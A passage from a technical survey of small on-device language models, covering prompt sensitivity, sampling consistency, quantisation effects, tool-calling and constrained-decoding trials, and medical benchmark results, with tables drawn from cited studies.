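| Gemma 3 4B | 45.6 | 25.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
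| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

For the three sub-2B models, changing the prompt shifted accuracy by 20 to 40 points on film reviews (SST-2) and by 41 to 46 points on news topics (AG News). A developer who tests only one prompt could therefore badly misjudge how the model will perform with another.

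DeepSeek's 7B model, which was trained to reason using the outputs of a much larger model, was the least stable. Its accuracy on SST-2 varied by 91.6 points across prompts, so it scored at most 8.4% with its worst prompt, while guessing between "positive" and "negative" would score about 50%. Most responses to that prompt probably contained no answer the scorer could read. The test allowed only 32 tokens per answer, which is very little for a model trained to reason before it answers.

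A small spread can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B varied by only 3.6 points on MMLU-Pro, but a model that gets few questions right with any prompt cannot lose many points.

Model size did not reliably predict spread. The rank correlation between the two, which would be −1 if stability always increased with size, was −0.244 on AG News, 0.015 on ARC-Challenge, 0.261 on SST-2, 0.304 on MMLU-Pro and 0.474 on MNLI, and none was statistically significant.

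With ten models, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if it is above about 0.65 or below about −0.65. A rough 95% interval for the ARC-Challenge result runs from −0.63 to 0.65. The sample is therefore large enough to rule out a very strong link between size and stability, with a correlation beyond about −0.8, but on most of the benchmarks it can't rule out a moderate one. The correlations are also sensitive to single models. Without the DeepSeek model, the correlation on AG News changes from −0.24 to about −0.44.

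Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones from the same family, a comparison that avoids some of the differences in training. Gemma 3 4B had a wider spread than the 1B version on all five benchmarks, and Llama 3.2 3B was not more stable than the 1B version on any of them. Qwen2.5 7B was more stable than the 3B version on three benchmarks and less stable on two.

### Measuring individual answers

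Prompt spread compares total scores, so it misses changes that cancel out. If a new wording turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the spread is zero.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions instead. They used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase questions from two factual tests (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematics tests (GSM8K and MATH-500), then discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original or changed its meaning. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning, depending on the dataset. The models answered in free text with deterministic decoding, so the differences came from the wording.

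The table covers five of the six Qwen3 sizes tested. A mismatch means the outcome for the original wording (right, wrong or, on the factual tests, declined) differs from the most common outcome over all wordings. The last column gives the share of GSM8K questions on which the outcome varied at all.

| Model | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TruthfulQA | Mismatch, GSM8K | Mixed outcomes, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
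| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.1% | 21.9% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 16.5% |

Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wording and when each question was scored by its most common outcome, even though the outcome differed for 23% of the questions.

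On SimpleQA, wording also affected whether a small model declined to answer. Qwen3 1.7B got only about 1% of the questions right, but its outcome varied between wordings on 47% of them, so most of that variation must have been between answering wrongly and declining. A hallucination rate measured with one wording per question may therefore be a poor predictor of whether the model will decline a particular question when a user phrases it differently.

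Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on average. This doesn't contradict the audit, which compared total scores across seven families. Part of the improvement in consistency comes from higher accuracy. Qwen3 32B solved 94% of the problems in GSM8K, while the 0.6B version solved 63%, so the larger model had fewer questions on which its answers could vary.

Other studies also tend to find that size helps. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave 50 open models the same questions in five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They masked every combination of words in each question to estimate how each group of words raised or lowered the right answer's score, then measured how much these effects changed between templates. The effects changed less in larger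 models than in smaller ones of the same series, less in chat models than in base models, and less when the prompt included a worked example. Even when the final answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strongest effects changed substantially.

*Promptception* (2025), a study of models that also process images, found the 1B model the most sensitive to its prompt and the 8B and 38B models about equally sensitive. But *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that, for much larger models, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts rose slightly with size, from 0.133 for Llama 2 7B chat to 0.156 for the 70B version.

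Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change a small model's answer. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations*, tested Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B on 1,200 questions, each with its options in eight orders, and took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. At 16 bits, the 0.6B model chose a different option in at least one order for 77% of the questions, and the 1.7B model did so for 55%. Part of the cause is a preference for certain positions. The 0.6B model chose position D for 40% of its answers, although the correct option appeared equally often in all four positions.

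### Asking the same question ten times

Repeating an identical prompt isolates the effect of sampling. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran every question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam with four options per question, and MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical licensing questions with five options each. They tested models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and, for comparison, three much larger ones.

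They counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten. They equate this with a success rate of 99%, but a less reliable model can also pass. If a model gives one option 90% of the time, its chance of giving that option at least nine times in ten is

0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.74.

The table shows the share of MMLU-Redux questions that each model answered consistently. The last column gives the share of those answers that were correct at a temperature of 0.3.

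| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | Right when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 2B base | 24% | 7% | 3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 53% | 25% | 11% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% | 84% |

Pinhanez and colleagues report that the small models were 50% to 80% consistent at low temperatures, excluding Granite 3.1 2B base, which they treated as an outlier. Its consistency was low at least partly because it is a base model, since the 8B base models were also less consistent than their chat versions.

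Overall accuracy showed almost none of this. Across the ten runs on MMLU-Redux, the standard deviation of the small models' accuracy was always below one percentage point. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) also found very little variation in total scores over five runs, for models such as DeepSeek Chat 3.2. The paper warns that a model can be consistent and still systematically wrong.

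The MedQA results for Granite's chat models illustrate that warning. At a temperature of 0.3, the 2B and 8B versions of the same release each answered 75% of questions consistently. But the 2B model's consistent answers were right only 29% of the time, compared with 42% for the 8B model. The 2B model gave a consistent but wrong answer to 53% of all questions.

Whether agreement at a higher temperature is a good sign depends on how well the model knows the subject. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU-Redux, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 made consistent answers less common but increased the proportion of them that were correct from 73% to 86%. For Granite 3.1 2B on MedQA, the same change lowered that proportion from 29% to 15%, which is worse than guessing among five options.

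Consistency can depend on fine-tuning as well as size. One version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on medical data answered 96% of the MedQA questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3, compared with 72% for the base model.

There appears to be no comparable published test of models under two billion parameters, but the letter probabilities that Khan and colleagues recorded allow a rough estimate of how often sampling would change an answer. On average, Qwen3 0.6B gave its preferred letter 68% of the probability shared among the four letters, and Qwen3 1.7B gave it 91%. If an app sampled from those letters at a temperature of 1.0, it would choose another letter about 32% of the time with the 0.6B model and 9% with the 1.7B model. Lower temperatures would reduce both figures.

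### How rounding changes an answer

Greedy decoding would remove the variation between repeated runs, but a phone usually runs a compressed copy of the model, which may give a different answer from the original.

Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest step on its block's scale. In the simplest form, the step size is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by the highest whole number available, which is 7 at 4 bits and 127 at 8 bits.

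Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.70. At 4 bits the step is 0.10, so a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.30 and a weight of −0.04 becomes 0. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and the weights become 0.259 and −0.039. A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for every other weight in its block, which is one reason to keep blocks small. Khan and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding set about 16% of the weights in Qwen3 0.6B to zero, compared with 1% at 8 bits.

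These errors pass through every layer and slightly change the final probabilities. If Canberra has 48% and Sydney 47%, a shift of one point towards Sydney reverses the answer, but the same shift does not change the answer if Canberra has 80%. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) found during text generation that the 16-bit and 4-bit models gave nearly the same probabilities for most tokens, and that the chosen token changed where the top two were almost tied. In a long answer, one such change affects everything the model generates afterwards.

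### The same small model at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Two studies led by the same Intel researcher provide the most direct evidence on models under two billion parameters. Both test Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B on questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing plausible continuations), so they don't independently confirm each other. Both simulate compression by rounding the weights in the main layers, while keeping the embeddings and the computation at 16 bits.

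Khan and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, using the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. The last column gives the share of answers that changed when the options were reordered.

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Changed with order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.687 | 42% |
| | 8 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 0.183 | 0.683 | 43% |
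| | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.686 | 40% |
| | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.560 | 64% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 | 28% |
| | 8 | 67.0% | 91.0% | 0.240 | 0.778 | 29% |
| | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.782 | 26% |
| | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.750 | 34% |

At 8 and 6 bits, both models performed about as well as the originals. The slightly higher scores at 6 bits are unexplained, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that rounding improves a model. At 4 bits, the 0.6B model lost 14 points of accuracy and the 1.7B model lost 6. At 3 bits, both were close to random guessing.

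The 0.6B model's confidence did not fall along with its accuracy. At 4 bits, it still assigned an average of 68% to its chosen letter but was right only 35% of the time. Its probabilities also became much worse at ranking answers, and their AUROC fell from 0.687 to 0.560. An app that used them to decide when to decline would lose most of that signal. The 1.7B model kept nearly all of its ranking ability.

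At 4 bits, the 0.6B model often answered by position, choosing A 78% of the time. For one question about which items would be most useful at home during a power failure, the 16-bit model chose flashlights and batteries in all four orders shown. The 4-bit model chose whatever was in position A each time, so it was right once.

The second study, *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026), counted how many answers changed between copies of a model with nearly the same accuracy. On 8,398 questions, with the options in a single order, Qwen3 0.6B scored 49.6% at 16 bits and 49.5% at 8 bits, but 5.0% of its answers differed. Between 8 and 6 bits, 15.8% of its answers (about 1,330) changed, while accuracy rose by 0.3 points, a net gain of roughly 25 correct answers. For the 1.7B model, accuracy rose by 0.1 points and 9.8% of the answers changed.

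At 4 bits the changes were much larger, and they depended on the block size, so two files labeled "4-bit" can behave quite differently. With blocks of 128 weights, Qwen3 0.6B scored 36.8% and gave a different answer from the 8-bit copy on 50.6% of the questions. With blocks of 32, it scored 39.6% and gave a different answer on 44.0%. The 1.7B model with blocks of 32 scored 60.8%, down from 67.5% at 8 bits, and gave a different answer from its own 8-bit copy on 27.8%.

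A developer can't easily predict from the 16-bit model which answers will be unstable on the phone. Khan and colleagues scored each question by how often its answer changed with the order of the options. The scores at 16 and 8 bits closely matched, with rank correlations of 0.95 for the 0.6B model and 0.97 for the 1.7B model, but between 16 and 4 bits the correlations fell to 0.20 and 0.64. Even on the questions that the 16-bit 0.6B model had answered with the widest margins, the 4-bit version's answers changed with the order about half the time.

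### Better rounding and training for it

These losses are probably larger than those of a good 4-bit product, because both studies used the simplest kind of rounding. More careful methods choose the rounded values to preserve each layer's output on sample text. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) tested two of them, GPTQ and AWQ, on a larger and older model, Llama 2 7B chat. At 4 bits, the model lost only about 0.6 points on MMLU, but 7.5% to 8.3% of its answers flipped. The 13B version lost about 0.15 points, and 6.4% to 6.5% of its answers flipped. The comparison with Qwen3 can't separate the effect of the method from that of model size.

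Khan and colleagues also tried adding random noise of the same strength as the 4-bit rounding error. In the 0.6B model, two draws of noise gave accuracies of 38.6% and 33.4%, on either side of the 35.1% for rounding. In the 1.7B model, noise reduced accuracy much more than rounding did, to 50.0% compared with 61.8%. The size of the error alone therefore doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses.

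Neither Qwen3 study separates lost facts from other causes of lower scores. In Khan and T's study, the 0.6B model's score on MMLU questions, which test knowledge more directly than HellaSwag, fell from 41.8% at 8 bits to 32.7% at 4 bits with blocks of 128. But an MMLU score also depends on reading the options, and a model biased towards one letter can miss a question it could answer in another format. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiment measured stored facts directly and found a large loss at 4 bits, but only in models with at most half a billion parameters.

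Quantisation-aware training is meant to prevent such losses by exposing the model to rounding before release. The training software keeps a precise copy of each weight but uses the rounded version to compute the model's output, then measures the error in that output and adjusts the precise copy. A small change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so ordinary calculus would give no direction for improvement. The software therefore calculates the adjustment as if the rounded value changed in a straight line with the precise one.

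In the earlier example, the precise weight is 0.26 and the model computes with 0.30. If this rounding makes the output worse, training lowers the precise weight a little at a time. Once it drops below 0.25, the rounded weight becomes 0.20. Training also adjusts the other weights to suit the rounded values that the finished model will use.

Quantization-aware training should help most at 4 bits and below, where rounding errors are large. Even if the compressed model has good average accuracy, its answers may differ from those of the 16-bit release, because the training also changes the weights. To measure the benefit for reliability, researchers would need to compare 4-bit copies of the same sub-2B model made with and without this training on changed answers and calibration as well as accuracy.

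### The same file on different hardware

Even with identical weights and greedy decoding, a model can give different answers on different devices, because computers round the results of calculations, so their order can affect the output. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Starting at 256 and adding 1 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

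A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and different chips and programs add them in different orders. The order can also depend on how many requests a program processes together. Because the sums are rounded, a different order can give a slightly different result. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, just as rounding the weights can.

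There is little direct evidence on how often small models' answers change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small models that make a decision in a single pass, describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland on two such models. They measured how many answers changed when they switched the software engine, restarted it, or changed the number of requests processed together, and counted only changes beyond that level as effects of quantisation. Without such a baseline, researchers can mistake changes that would have happened anyway for effects of compression.

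No published experiment appears to have run the same sub-2B model on several phone chips and counted the answers that changed. Developers could do this without knowing the correct answers. They would run the same questions with greedy decoding on each supported phone, using the finished app's prompt and model file, and compare the outputs. If the phones gave different answers to a question, at least one of those answers would need checking, but matching answers could still be wrong.

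## Tool-calling trials: whether outputs can be executed

A program that acts on a model's answer usually can't ignore stray words or a missing bracket the way a human reader can, and it may carry out a wrong instruction before anyone sees it. Assistants that set alarms or send messages rely on tool calls. The app describes its functions, or tools, in the prompt. The model generates the name of a tool and the values to run it with, and the app runs the tool.

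### One call, four checks

Most apps expect the call in JSON, a format that stores data as named fields inside braces. Suppose a user asks for a 30-minute meeting with Leo about the budget at 3 pm tomorrow, and the model generates this:

```
{"tool": "create_calendar_event",
 "arguments": {"date": "2026-10-08", "start_time": "15:00",
               "duration_minutes": 180,
               "attendee": "Leo", "topic": "budget"}}
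```

The call has to pass four checks.

1. The text must parse as JSON. This one does, but an introduction such as "Here is the call:" would make a strict parser reject it.
2. The tool must exist and suit the request, as it does here.
3. Every required argument must be present and have the right type. The duration is a number, so it passes. In quotation marks it would be text, and many calendars would refuse it.
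4. The values must match the request. They don't, because the meeting would last three hours.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports this error from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (the date, time and topic above are invented). A phone can check on its own a call's structure, whether the tool exists, and whether the arguments have the right types, but it generally can't check the values because it has no list of right answers. A malformed call is therefore often the safer failure, since the app can detect it and retry or show an error, while a well-formed call with a wrong value runs.

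### A hundred requests that state every value

*Beyond Fluent Generation* tests five sub-2B models on 100 requests, 20 for each of five simulated tools: weather, web search, calculation, email and to-do lists. Every request names the tool and gives all the values, so the model only has to copy them into the right structure. The models run at 32-bit precision, once with greedy decoding and once with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Before parsing, a repair step removes formatting marks and keeps only the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace.

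The table shows how many of the 100 calls had survived after each check.

| Model | Decoding | Parseable after repair | Right tool | All arguments | Right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | greedy | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| | sampling | 83 | 82 | 79 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | greedy | 82 | 75 | 72 | 72 |
| | sampling | 54 | 42 | 35 | 32 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat | greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
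| | sampling | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | sampling | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Phi-1.5 | greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | sampling | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scores in these trials had very little to do with model size. Four of the models have between 1.1 and 1.55 billion parameters, yet their best scores range from 0 to 79, and the smallest model beats three of them.

Qwen2.5-0.5B did much worse with sampling than with greedy decoding. It got 50 requests right with greedy decoding but not with sampling, and only 10 the other way around, a difference far too large to be chance. For the 1.5B model the counts were 15 and 19, so its apparent gain from sampling could easily be chance.

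Without the repair step, only 5 of the 1,000 complete responses were valid JSON, all of them from Qwen2.5-1.5B with sampling. Even with repair, most failures were still parsing failures. The paper reports their share as 89.4% (588 of 658 failures), but its stage-by-stage results add up to 688 of 732, or 94%.

The repair rule probably caused some of these failures. If a model generates a correct call and then repeats it, the text from the first brace to the last contains two objects, which isn't valid JSON. The malformed outputs included repeated objects, Python code, lists in place of named fields, and incomplete calls. Repair software could instead stop at the end of the first complete object. That would recover some calls, but when a model produces two different calls, the software would run the first even if the second was better.

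The test was easy in that the models did not have to interpret the request, but the set-up put them at a disadvantage. TinyLlama, the only model explicitly tuned for chat, ran without its chat template (the special markers that separate instructions from replies in its training data). All five models date from 2023 or 2024. The trial used only one sampling run and did not test compressed weights. The paper names the Raspberry Pi and several other small boards as possible targets, but all the measurements come from an ordinary computer. The scores are therefore poor estimates of what a current chat model would achieve on one of those boards.

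### An average that hides a fixed failure

Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 75% overall with greedy decoding, but whether a given request worked depended on the tool.

| Decoding | Calculation | To-do | Email | Search | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Sampling | 70% | 95% | 85% | 75% | 70% |

All 20 weather calls failed because of their formatting, although the model could generally copy the values. Repeating a request wouldn't help, because greedy decoding produces the same output for the same prompt. An app built on this set-up could pass a demonstration with calculations and emails but fail on every weather request.

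These failures are easy to detect because none of the 25 failed calls could be parsed. The sampling run got 19 of those 25 requests right, so an app that tried greedy decoding first and sampled once whenever parsing failed would have got 94 of the 100 calls right. This figure comes from combining the two runs afterwards, and a new trial might not match it. A retry also adds delay, since the 1.5B model averaged 31 seconds for a response of at most 50 tokens on the study's computer.

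### Worked examples, fine-tuning and a phone chip

The requests in *Small Models, Big Tasks* are more realistic. The model gets an ordinary request and descriptions of the available functions, and has to choose the function and work out the argument values itself. Only one of the study's five models, DeepSeek-Coder, has under two billion parameters (1.35 billion). It ran 5,000 requests at 16-bit precision on a server and 100 at 4-bit precision on a development kit with a phone processor.

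| Preparation | Parseable, 16-bit server | Fully correct, 16-bit server | Parseable, 4-bit phone kit | Fully correct, 4-bit phone kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 7.3% | 4.7% | 40% | 30% |
| Three worked examples | 89.4% | 46.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned on 55,000 examples | 99.4% | 80.7% | 41% | 32% |

On the server, three worked examples in the prompt taught the model the format much better than the content. If both columns count all requests, as the figures suggest, about 43% of its outputs parsed as calls but were wrong in some way. Fine-tuning, which continues training on examples of the task, reduced that to about 19% and made the model less sensitive to noise in the prompt. Adding a string of random characters after the request cut the share of fully correct outputs from 46.8% to 33.8% with worked examples, but only from 80.7% to 78.7% after fine-tuning.

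The fine-tuned model's score fell from about 81% on the server to 32% on the phone kit, so testing only on a server would have greatly overestimated its performance on the phone. Rounding to 4 bits can't plausibly explain the whole difference, because the score with instructions alone rose from 5% to 30%. Something else probably changed as well, such as how the software formatted the prompt or determined when to stop generating. Artificial Analysis lists similar problems in phone software, including chat templates that omit tool calls and parsers that drop some calls when a model makes several at once.

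The larger models also had trouble stopping. Phi-2, StarCoder2-3B and Stable Code 3B, which have 2.8 to 3 billion parameters, produced no parseable output even after fine-tuning. In a sample of the untuned models' responses, some contained the right call but continued with an unrelated new request.

### Models built for tools, and whether they decline

Newer models under two billion parameters are trained specifically for tool calls. The smallest with detailed public results is FunctionGemma, a 270-million-parameter model that Google intends developers to fine-tune for their own apps. The scores in Google's *FunctionGemma model card* come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool use.

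| Task | Written by the test's designers | Collected from users |
|---|---|---|
| One function available | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Choose among several functions | 63.5% | 25.7% |
| Several calls to one function | 39.0% | 22.9% |
| Several calls to different functions | 29.5% | 20.8% |

The lower scores on users' requests better indicate how an app that accepts free-form speech or typing would perform. Fine-tuning helps when the range of actions is narrow. Google reports that it raised the score from 58% to 85% on a set of phone commands, such as turning on the flashlight, though about one command in seven would still fail. The tuned model takes up 288 MB at 8 bits. By Google's measurements, a Samsung S25 Ultra would need about half a second to generate a 32-token call, which is fast enough to feel immediate.

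A tool-calling model should also make no call when none of its tools can handle a request, as when a user asks a flashlight-and-calendar assistant to order a taxi. FunctionGemma made no call on 73.7% of such requests, so about a quarter of them would have triggered some action. It made a call only 61.1% of the time when a tool did fit, so the 73.7% partly reflects a general tendency not to call tools.

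Scoring can reward that reluctance. In *TinyLLM*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested two 1.1-billion-parameter models, TinyLlama and TinyAgent, on the same leaderboard. Both scored 20% on the designers' tasks, which is the score for a perfect result in one of five equally weighted categories and zero in the rest. The only category they passed was the one where no tool fits. Most likely, neither model produced usable calls, and the scoring counted the absence of calls as a correct decision not to use a tool. In Artificial Analysis's phone benchmark, tasks where no tool fits make up a third of the tool-calling score, so a model that never called a tool would get 33%. The best scores at launch in August 2026 were 77% for Qwen3.5 9B and 76% for Nanbeige4.2-3B, both well above two billion parameters.

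Liquid AI's results for its small models are harder to assess. The company tested its 1.2-billion-parameter tool model on a private benchmark, built to keep test questions out of the training data, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Liquid AI's documentation page *LFM2-1.2B-Tool* now directs developers to the general LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct model, which the company considers more accurate at tool calls.

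Liquid AI reports that LFM2.5-350M reached an accuracy above 95% after a partner fine-tuned it for smart-home, banking and terminal commands. It matters whether such a figure measures single calls or whole conversations, because if each call succeeds 95% of the time and errors are independent, a task that needs five calls succeeds 77% of the time.

### How constrained decoding works

Repair software tries to fix an output after the model has generated it. Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation by allowing only tokens that fit a schema, in which the developer lists the fields a call must have and the type of each.

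1. Before generation, the software converts the schema into a grammar that defines every permitted sequence of characters.
2. The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual.
3. The software checks which tokens the grammar permits at this point and sets the probability of all others to zero. This is called masking.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%, picks a token by greedy decoding or sampling, and updates its position in the grammar.
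5. It repeats the last three steps until the object is complete.

Suppose a model is copying a price of 4.98 from a receipt, and the schema requires a number. In this invented example, the model assigns a probability of 70% to a quotation mark, which would turn the price into text, 20% to the digit 4, 5% to the digit 3 and 5% to a dollar sign. Masking removes the quotation mark and the dollar sign, and rescaling raises the 4 to 80% and the 3 to 20%, so greedy decoding picks the 4.

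Chavan (2026) found this error in Qwen3 0.6B in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*. When asked to extract data from a receipt, the model wrote prices as text, and masking corrected all of them. Chavan tested five models on 14 tasks, with and without masking, using 16-bit precision and greedy decoding. The table shows the results for XGrammar, the faster of two masking programs.

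| Model | Valid format, unmasked | Valid format, masked | Content score, unmasked | Content score, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With masking, the 1B Llama scored higher than the 3B version did without it. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare each schema and slowed generation by less than 4%. The other program, Outlines, took 2 to 5 seconds per schema on average and up to 19.5 seconds for the most complex one. The choice of program could therefore matter a great deal on a phone.

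With 14 tasks, each one counts for about 7 percentage points. Masking fixed the format on one task for Qwen3 0.6B and on three for Llama 3.2 1B. Chavan concludes that a gap in content remains and depends on model size, but for Qwen3 0.6B the whole gap comes from one task, which required a web search followed by an email. The model produced only the search, with or without masking, and the schema accepted a single call.

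A stricter schema could have required two calls, but it couldn't have ensured that the email made sense. With masking, Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls and received full marks even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scoring only checked that the required fields were present.

### When the format is right and the answer gets worse

In Ray's larger trial, masking sometimes made the content worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B each answered 1,000 short problems, such as how many balls remain in a box after someone adds some and removes others. In one condition the prompt only asked for JSON, and in the other, masking enforced a schema with an answer field.

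| | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced by masking |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any format | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid format | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answer in a valid format | 49.5% | 88.9% |

Masking hardly changed the share of outputs that were both usable by an app and correct. Without masking, 38.5% of the outputs were malformed, so the app could have rejected them. With masking, it would have accepted practically all of the outputs, although nearly nine in ten answers were wrong.

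The effect varied by model. The two Qwen models lost 12 and 20 points in answer accuracy. Ray records a loss of zero for SmolLM2 because the paper's measure doesn't go below zero, but the averages imply that the model's usable right answers rose by about 16 points. SmolLM2 had more to gain because its unmasked outputs were often malformed. This also helps to reconcile the results with Chavan's, where most of the improvement came from tasks where the unmasked format had failed.

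The type of problem matters too. On the arithmetic questions, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. A schema that has room only for an answer stops the model from writing out intermediate steps, which small models may need.

The calendar requests are the most worrying case, because masking lowered accuracy even though the format was already perfect without it. Over 200 requests, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 91.5% of the calls right when the prompt asked for JSON and 48.0% when masking enforced the same fields. Of the 104 failures with masking, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error.

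Ray argues that solving a problem and formatting the answer compete for a small model's limited capacity, but the calendar errors don't fit this explanation very well. The dates were right, even though they had to be worked out from expressions such as "tomorrow". The errors were in the duration, which only had to be copied from the request. A problem specific to the duration field in that schema seems more likely than a general loss of ability. If so, a different schema might avoid the errors, but a developer would have to check the values in test calls to find out.

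Ray recommends letting the model solve the task without format constraints and enforcing the format afterwards. The calendar result supports this less than it appears to, because the unmasked calls were already valid. Ray had a program rewrite them in the required form, so the score was bound to stay at 91.5%. When the unconstrained answer isn't well formed, the app needs either a reliable parser or a second pass through the model.

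Masking can also prevent the model from declining a request. If the grammar permits only tool calls, and the only tools are a flashlight and a calendar, the model has to answer a request for a taxi by calling one of them. The schema therefore needs an explicit "no suitable tool" option, and the model still has to choose it when no tool fits.

Ordinary code can catch some of the remaining errors. *Beyond Fluent Generation* recommends treating each call as a proposal, checking it against fixed rules on permissions and ranges, and asking the user to confirm anything consequential. When the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the call contained 180 minutes, a range check would probably have accepted the duration, but a rule that compared it with the numbers in the request would have caught the error.

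## Trials in medicine, translation and other decisions

Small models sometimes give a well-formed answer with the wrong content. Scheduling a three-hour meeting instead of a half-hour one is a nuisance that the user will probably notice, but the same kind of error in first aid advice or a translated safety notice can hurt someone before anyone spots it. Few researchers have tested sub-2B models on such tasks, and fewer have done so on a phone, so much of the evidence comes from larger models and from servers.

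### Exam questions and clinical cases

Most tests of medical knowledge are multiple-choice exams, in which the question lists the relevant findings and the right answer is one of the options. Models with somewhat more than two billion parameters can do well on them. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5 4B scored 78.8% on the MedQA licensing questions when it answered directly. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 86.2%, but its average time per question on a data-centre processor rose from 10 seconds to 81. Granite 3.1 2B did much worse on MedQA in the repetition experiment.

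*Medicine on the Edge* (Nissen, Zagar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on iPhones and iPads using AMEGA, a benchmark that describes 20 patients and asks open questions about their diagnosis and treatment. Such questions are closer to real cases than multiple-choice questions are. GPT-4o graded the answers against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

| Model | Precision | Score out of 1,000 |
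|---|---|---|
| BioMedical 1B | 4-bit | 177 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 8-bit | 180 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit | 257 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit | 401 |
| Phi 3 mini (3.8B) | 4-bit | 465 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4-bit | 465 |
| Aloe 8B (medical) | 4-bit | 491 |

The best sub-2B model got about a quarter of the points. A far larger model got the highest score in the benchmark's original study, equivalent to 726. The total score doesn't distinguish omitted steps from harmful ones, so it can't show how often the 1B model's advice was dangerous.

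BioMedical 1B, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with extra medical training, scored 79 points lower than the original. Nissen and colleagues noticed that some models' answers looked like exam questions, with unrequested lettered options. Training on exams may therefore have taught some models the exam format and made them worse at open questions. The problem doesn't affect all medically trained models, since two 8B ones had the highest scores.

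Memory limited the choice of model more than speed did. On an iPhone 13, which has 4 GB of memory, iOS shuts down any app that uses more than 2.25 GB. Both 1B models ran. DeepSeek R1 1.5B needed 2.24 GB before it had processed any text, and iOS shut it down.

### Choosing a category and recalling a diagnosis

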